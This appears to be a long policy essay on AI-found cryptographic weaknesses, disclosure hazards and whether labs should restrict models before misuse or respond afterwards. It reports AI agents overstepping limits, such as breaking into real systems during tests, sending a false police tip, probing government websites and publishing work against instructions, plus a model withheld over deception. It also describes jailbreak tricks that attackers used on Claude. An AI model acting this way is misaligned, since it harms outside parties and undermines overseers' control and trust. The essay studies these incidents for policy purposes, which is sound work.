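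Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. That evening he told followers on X to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common methods of protecting data online. In a post he later deleted, Prince suggested that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA.

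Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves. Each owner has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key calculated from it. The calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The owner uses the private key to sign a payment, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Someone who could work out the private key from the public key could spend the owner's money.

The price fell sharply within hours of Prince's posts:

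| Time | Approximate Bitcoin price |
|---|---|
| Wednesday night, shortly after Prince's posts | $59,300 |
| Low on Thursday morning | $50,900 |
| Later on Thursday | $54,300 |
| Friday morning | $50,000 |
| Saturday, before the companies' joint statement | $43,300 |
| Saturday, within hours of the statement | $44,700 |

Torpey (2026) reports the first two prices in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, and The Korea Times (2026) reports the partial recovery in *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

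### How much of the fall the scare caused

Bitcoin was already falling before anyone mentioned these discoveries. By 6 December it had lost more than 40% of its value since 4 September, according to *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026). The price was then near $44,000, which implies a September price of at least $73,000, so roughly half of the three-month loss came before Prince's posts. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) lists other causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the Binance exchange in October, uncertainty about US regulation, and expectations of higher interest rates.

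Those causes could explain a slow decline over the autumn, but not why the price dropped 14% in one night. The timing strongly suggests that the encryption scare caused the drop, though the government's notices and Prince's posts came too close together to separate their effects.

Borrowing made the fall larger. When traders have borrowed money to bet that a price will rise, exchanges close their positions automatically once losses grow too large, and those forced sales push the price down further. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), uses figures from the cryptocurrency site CoinDesk and the data company CoinGlass to put forced closures at $4.48 billion in 24 hours, about 82% of it in bets on rising prices. The size of the crash is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous traders thought the discoveries were.

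Rumours added to the alarm. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the relevant mathematical problems, but two senior OpenAI researchers denied it. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch to newer methods quickly.

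The crash came before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on Saturday 5 December, so the statement can't have caused it. The companies confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name any algorithm. Bitcoin rose about 3%, then lost the gain the same afternoon.

The companies' reassurance didn't say whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves, and Bitcoin owners also care about threats that are not immediate. The bank Standard Chartered cut its year-end Bitcoin price forecast from $100,000 to $60,000 because of the risk that AI and quantum computing pose to some wallets. Its head of digital assets research estimated that about two million bitcoins, worth roughly $89 billion at Saturday's prices, were in wallets whose public keys were already exposed. He thought the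 problem could be solved, but that a fix would be hard to coordinate because nobody is in charge of Bitcoin.

Sabin blames much of the panic on the companies' silence, which left prominent people to offer their own alarming interpretations. This is plausible, but more detail would not necessarily have prevented a crash. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, saying so on Wednesday would probably have sent Bitcoin down further and shown thieves where to look. If they don't, a sentence saying that Bitcoin was unaffected might have calmed the market.

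The companies had a reason not to give even that reassurance. If they had publicly cleared every safe system, anyone could have identified the weak ones by elimination. To keep the weak ones secret, they had to stay silent about the safe ones too.

### What an announcement gives away

Researchers call the risk of harm from spreading true information an *information hazard*. Publishing a working attack is the obvious example. A lab can also help attackers just by announcing that an attack exists, because attackers then know a search for it is likely to succeed.

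An announcement can prompt an attack even if it reveals nothing about the method. In a hypothetical example, a criminal group is considering a search that would cost $10 million, for a weakness that would be worth $100 million to it. If the group thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the search is worth $5 million on average, so it doesn't bother. If the group raises its estimate to 25% after an announcement, the search is worth $25 million and it starts work.

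The joint statement is short, but it contains clues about where to look for the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out ordinary programming mistakes. They also said the US government's post-quantum standards were not affected, which points to older methods. Both companies had made discoveries separately, according to the statement, so another well-equipped group might reasonably expect to succeed too. Prince's advice about RSA and elliptic curves may have narrowed the search further, if it was accurate.

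The companies withheld their exact discovery timelines as well as their methods. A rival could use the dates to work out roughly how long the search had taken and which models were available at the time, and then estimate what it would cost to repeat the work.

A lab that finds a software flaw can tell the maintainer privately and wait for a patch before publishing it. It can't do this with a weakness in widely used cryptography, because thousands of organisations have to replace their systems, and nobody can organise that in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Most organisations have less money and fewer experts, so they will probably take longer, and attackers will have that time to search for weaknesses.

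The companies can be more open when nobody depends on the affected system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview and named the targets: HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers almost nothing while letting other researchers check the work.

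The cryptographer Matthew Green thought that AI had become good at this work at an ideal time, because the world is choosing new cryptographic methods and researchers can discard weak candidates before anyone relies on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is much more reassuring about HAWK than about the older methods that still protect most of the internet.

### Slowing research or slowing disclosure

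The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that labs should not stop looking for discoveries like these, even if they are dangerous. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), written the day before the joint statement, distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing down discovery itself. She supports caution about publishing, particularly when people need time to assess a weakness and protect deployed systems.

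She argues against slowing research because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. If people stop trying, the weaknesses remain but nobody knows which systems to replace. She adds that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so an adversary might find the same weaknesses and keep them secret.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her article in their joint statement, have an even more direct interest in continuing their research, though neither interest makes the argument wrong.

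The argument depends on how soon others would make the discovery independently. If an adversary would find a weakness next year anyway, a lab that finds it now gives defenders a year's warning. If nobody else would find it for a decade, the lab has created a secret that someone might steal, and its announcement may prompt others to search for it. The two companies' separate discoveries suggest that others could follow, although both used unreleased models that few other labs could match. Since open-weight models have recently trailed the best public ones by months, a decade-long lead seems unlikely.

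Goldwasser's position also fits anticipatory restriction fairly well. A lab can keep testing what its models can do while limiting who sees the results and who uses the models. Deciding when to tell the public is harder, because attackers will also see the warning that defenders need.

### What the polls can show

Americans are worried about AI, but it is hard to tell how much company warnings contribute to that worry. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

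Both polls came after months of warnings about Mythos-class models, but people had also been hearing about lost jobs, lawsuits and AI in war. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may never have heard of Mythos Preview. Both polls were also taken before the December scare, so they can't show how people reacted to it.

Neither poll isolates the effect of a warning or a withheld release on trust or perceived risk. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same announcement. In one version, a company would release a powerful model. In another, it would release the model with a warning, and in a third, it would withhold the model because of the danger. Researchers could then ask how risky the model seemed, how much people trusted the company, and whether they planned to update their software.

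Withholding a model might make people trust the company more but also fear the technology more. A poll that measures only general concern would miss any increase in trust.

### Numbness and needless alarm

Sabin worries that repeated alarms will have a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people ignore a future warning that is fully justified. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In October, flaws in the programming language PHP led to fears that much of the internet would go offline, but the flaws proved much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. The encryption scare followed within weeks.

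The opposite worry is that people believe the alarms too readily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses a New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci about a rumour that spread on Monday 30 November, before the government's warning. The rumour was that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, and people online told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic published the research that evening. The paper was about a different kind of cryptography from RSA, and Goldwasser estimates that its main attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use.

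The essay argues that AI companies profit from such panics, but Parekh is inclined to disagree. Anthropic's shares rose that Monday after Amodei called for more regulation. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its share price was volatile, so one day's rise is weak evidence that it profits from fear.

Both worries could be right about different people, or about the same person a few months apart. Sabin bases the fear of numbness on recent episodes and cites no survey showing that anyone has stopped paying attention. The Bitcoin crash suggests that traders, at least, were still paying very close attention in early December.

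Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable. Suppose people at first consider the companies' warnings equally likely to be reliable (right 80% of the time) or unreliable (right 20% of the time). They would give the first warning a 50% chance of being right. After one false alarm, they should give the next warning a 32% chance, and after three, about 21%.

Even then, they shouldn't ignore the warning. If a hospital can avoid a $10 million loss by spending $1 million on preparation, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Preparing becomes a mistake only if the hospital spends far more than the warning justifies.

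False alarms are also hard to identify, because repairs made after a warning may prevent the predicted attacks. Outsiders can still check a warning that includes a date and a way to measure the threat, such as Anthropic's June forecast about rival models.

More specific instructions would help with both problems. A company can't always reveal which algorithm is weak, but it can tell a hospital which replacement to install and by when, and tell everyone else that they don't need to do anything yet. While ordinary people were getting advice about water jugs, the NSA gave operators of sensitive government networks that sort of guidance on 2 December.

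## Waiting for incidents and then responding

Warnings about AI can be wrong, and acting on even correct ones has drawbacks. A lab could avoid much of this by releasing its model with ordinary safeguards, watching how people use it, and responding to misuse when it occurs. Supporters of this approach argue that labs learn more from real use than from tests. Some add that making society harder to attack protects it better than trying to keep models away from attackers.

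### Learning from each release

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models, studies how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. It calls this approach *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* justifies the approach with a view of how AI improves. If AI went from harmless to world-changing in one leap, a lab would have no dangerous systems to practise on beforehand, so it would have to treat weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI writes that it handled GPT-2 this way. If AI improves in small steps instead, a lab can learn about later models from the current one, so releasing it helps make later models safer.

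This argument weakens when a dangerous skill improves sharply from one model to the next, which can happen even while general ability rises smoothly. Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at building exploits that watching criminals use the older model would have taught Anthropic little about what they might do with the new one.

In the same document, OpenAI also recommends acting before a risk has fully developed and says it may limit some models to trusted users. Iterative deployment is therefore a default with exceptions, and people disagree mainly about how readily to make them.

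The approach has worked on a small scale at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw the model get around restrictions in ways the company had not predicted from its tests. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor.

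But the model had already published some of its work outside the company, against instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but other people had seen and used the method. That did no harm, because the method was for training small language models. If the model had published an exploit, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective.

### Resilience instead of withholding

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend openness on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can stop AI capabilities from spreading for long, and would rather invest in *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A criminal who wants a phishing email can ask a model for a marketing email, and the model may be unable to tell the difference. An email filter has more context, and it works no matter which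 model wrote the message.

They also argue that withholding models can make society less resilient. If only a few companies control the strongest models, a failure at one of them does more damage, and fewer defenders can prepare with the tools that attackers will eventually have.

Events since April partly support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models was short, but attackers can no longer exploit the flaws that defenders fixed in that time, whatever model they use. The slow patching of open-source software also showed that resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore have a strong case against long restrictions, but a short restriction can help build resilience if the defenders who most need the model get access to it.

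### What a lab gains by waiting

The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows what a lab can learn from real misuse. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that looked innocent on their own. A test designer might have thought of both tricks, but Anthropic now knew that a well-funded group had used them successfully. Anthropic improved its classifiers in response.

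Anthropic also learned that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, but the attackers had to check everything, which made Claude less useful to them. A test that counts only successful attacks wouldn't measure the extra checking.

A lab that waits for misuse can respond narrowly, as Anthropic did when it banned the attackers' accounts and let everyone else keep using Claude Code. A lab that withholds a model before any misuse has to keep out many harmless people, because it doesn't yet know who the attackers are. Waiting also leads to fewer false alarms, such as holding back GPT-2 for nine months over feared misuse that nobody went on to observe.

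Broad access also helps defenders. Anthropic justified continuing to release models that people can misuse on this scale by saying that defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the campaign.

A lab can build up a large record of misuse over time. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, tags a September 2026 Anthropic report with 37 of the company's code names for malicious actors. Laboratory tests can't show who attacks and how.

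### From incident to fix

All these advantages depend on the lab finding out in time. After an incident happens, someone has to detect it, investigators have to work out which model and user were responsible, and the lab has to tell the people affected and then fix the problem. Harm can continue during all of these steps.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found it | When the public learned of it |
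|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign using Claude Code | Start date not published | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Break-in during an Anthropic test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer 2026 | During a later review | 25 September 2026 |

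Only the spying campaign was misuse. In the other cases, the companies were training, testing or internally using AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents did things nobody had asked them to do. These cases are still useful for measuring delays, because a lab keeps records of its own tests and has no outside attacker trying to deceive it. But labs may have been watching their customers more closely than their own tests.

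The attackers in the spying campaign went unnoticed long enough to get started, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Claude could find a flaw, build an exploit and get into a system in one to four hours. Breaking into a database and copying and sorting its contents took two to six hours. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had succeeded against a handful of its targets.

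Anthropic took much longer to find one of the break-ins in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

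The false police tip came from a routine exercise. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The Associated Press reported that they still called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

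Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or accessed data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Investigators who find traces of an agent can't always tell whose it was. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports on an investigation by the research lab Transluce, which found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI can check its own records, but the developer of an open-weight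 model usually has none, because attackers can run the model on their own machines.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed incidents only after outsiders reported them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a 4 September report by researchers who had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly.

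OpenAI then promised rules for reporting such incidents. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The government website incidents became public nine days later. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

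The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a European Union code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run only from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they would not have shortened the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find the January break-in. Companies also report to officials, not to the public. Thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit any of the code's categories.

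**Fixing the problem.** A lab that hosts its model can act quickly once it knows what happened. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI paused development of its models and later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. But a fix can't undo all the damage. The spying group appears to have passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks.

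Outsiders uncovered the wiki posts and the attempted hack of the Education Department, and Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing records for METR. So a lab that plans to respond to incidents would probably learn of them sooner if it let outsiders search its records regularly.

How much these delays matter depends on how fast harm accumulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals are certain to exploit a weakness in a model's safeguards and cost their victims $2 million a day until the lab fixes it. Victims would lose $20 million if the lab took ten days to respond, and $162 million if it took 81. Both are less than the $400 million that two months of withholding cost society in the earlier example, so the lab should release the model and respond to the misuse. But if the first attack could do $20 billion of damage in a day, even a one-day response would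 be too slow.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit neatly into either approach. According to Ray, the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, shortly before the model's planned October launch. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray reports that OpenAI had shelved the model. By November, customers were using its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

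OpenAI stopped the release before the model could harm any customers, because it was worried about the model's own deception and unauthorised actions. The decision was neither simply a response to an incident with that model nor an anticipatory restriction, which would have been aimed at misuse. But it followed a summer in which other OpenAI models had exceeded their instructions. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the government website incidents and paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*).

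Those incidents probably influenced the decision, though outsiders can't tell how much. Staff who had seen agents break into Hugging Face would know what unauthorised behaviour could lead to, and might take a poor test result more seriously. If so, OpenAI learned from experience, as iterative deployment intends, but Hugging Face suffered some of the harm. OpenAI also had a public-relations reason to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

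Several independent researchers welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices don't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted clear, government-led regulation. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

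Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison suits this model because the fault was in the product. It fits misuse less well, since few people would ask a carmaker to withhold a working car because robbers might drive it. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

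### How much proof, and from whom

Independent overseers would have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction. Researchers disagree about a similar question in government policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. They also want policy to produce better evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to be more open, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

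In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, especially new ones and those that are hard to measure. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own models and can choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first regulations to help people identify and study AI risks.

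Both groups want companies to reveal more and outsiders to have a better chance to investigate. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy that the science doesn't yet support, while Casper and colleagues worry more about companies using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Neither position requires waiting for an attack. If a lab could restrict a model only after someone had proved actual harm, test results like those for Mythos Preview could never justify a restriction on their own.

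Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a little harsh, because OpenAI also wrote that it should act before risks fully develop. But the company used GPT-2 as its example of outsized caution, which did seem to suggest that a lab should have firmer evidence before it withholds a model.

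The lab should supply most of the evidence, because it has the model, the test results and the records of use. Requiring it to prove that a model is safe would go too far, because that is the strong precautionary principle. It is more reasonable to require less proof of danger when the possible harm is harder to reverse or, as in the earlier decision rule, larger. Critics who want a model released could reasonably have to supply evidence too, such as a demonstration that public models can already do the same thing. Aisle attempted this with Mythos Preview, but its tests covered only part of what the model could do.

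### Comparing the two approaches

| | Anticipatory restriction | Reactive response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Makes most sense for harm that nobody can undo, such as the spread of a pathogen | Works for harm that people can repair, such as spam on a website |
| Speed of harm | Can help even if the first attack would do most of the damage | Works if harm builds up more slowly than the lab responds |
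| Detectability | Can prevent attacks that nobody would notice | Fails if nobody notices the attack |
| Cost of false alarms | High, because many harmless users lose access | Usually low, because limits fall on fewer people |
| What the lab learns | What the model can do in tests and with early partners | How attackers behave and whether safeguards hold up |

Responding after an incident is better for spam, most small frauds and clumsy behaviour by agents. People notice these problems fairly soon, each incident does limited damage, and the lab can fix the model while everyone keeps using it. If the government websites had received nothing worse than a few unwanted forms, withholding a model from millions of people would have been hard to justify.

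Restricting a model before any misuse makes more sense for biological weapons, because a lab can't wait for an outbreak to find out whether its model helps people make them. The case for early restriction is also fairly good for models that build exploits much better than any public model, because one person can use such a model to attack many systems before anyone responds. That case weakens as public models catch up.

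Espionage is a difficult case for both approaches. Spies try to stay hidden, and a victim can't get a secret back. Both are reasons to act early. But the spying group used abilities that programmers and defenders rely on too. Withholding Claude Code from all of them would have been a very large sacrifice to stop one group, which could have switched to another company's model.

Neither restricting models before misuse nor responding to incidents does much against harm that is hard to test for and hard to notice, such as a gradual decline in people's ability to recognise false information, which may involve no single incident to respond to. Building society's resilience is probably the better option for such harm, because schools, journalists and website operators can prepare without knowing which model will cause the problem.

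### Combining them

A lab can restrict the ability it considers most dangerous and still learn from real use of everything else, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A trial with a small group is informative only if it lasts long enough for the lab to notice problems. Suppose a lab takes 81 days on average to notice an incident, with the same chance each day of noticing one it has missed so far. In a thirteen-day trial, the length of Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon, it would notice only about 15% of the incidents that happened on the first day. If better monitoring cut the average to ten days, it would notice about 73% of them. A lab that wants short trials therefore has to improve its detection first.

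It also helps if the lab decides before launch what would make it withdraw access and who can give the order, because once a product is popular, its managers have a strong reason to explain an incident away. The lab could publish a trigger, such as a confirmed attack that the model made possible and older models could not have supported. It could also let an outside body check incident records against that trigger, which would partly meet Barez's demand for independent oversight.

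A lab that plans to publish a model's weights can use the same method at first, by hosting the model and watching how people use it. But it has to wait long enough for serious incidents to surface before publishing the weights.
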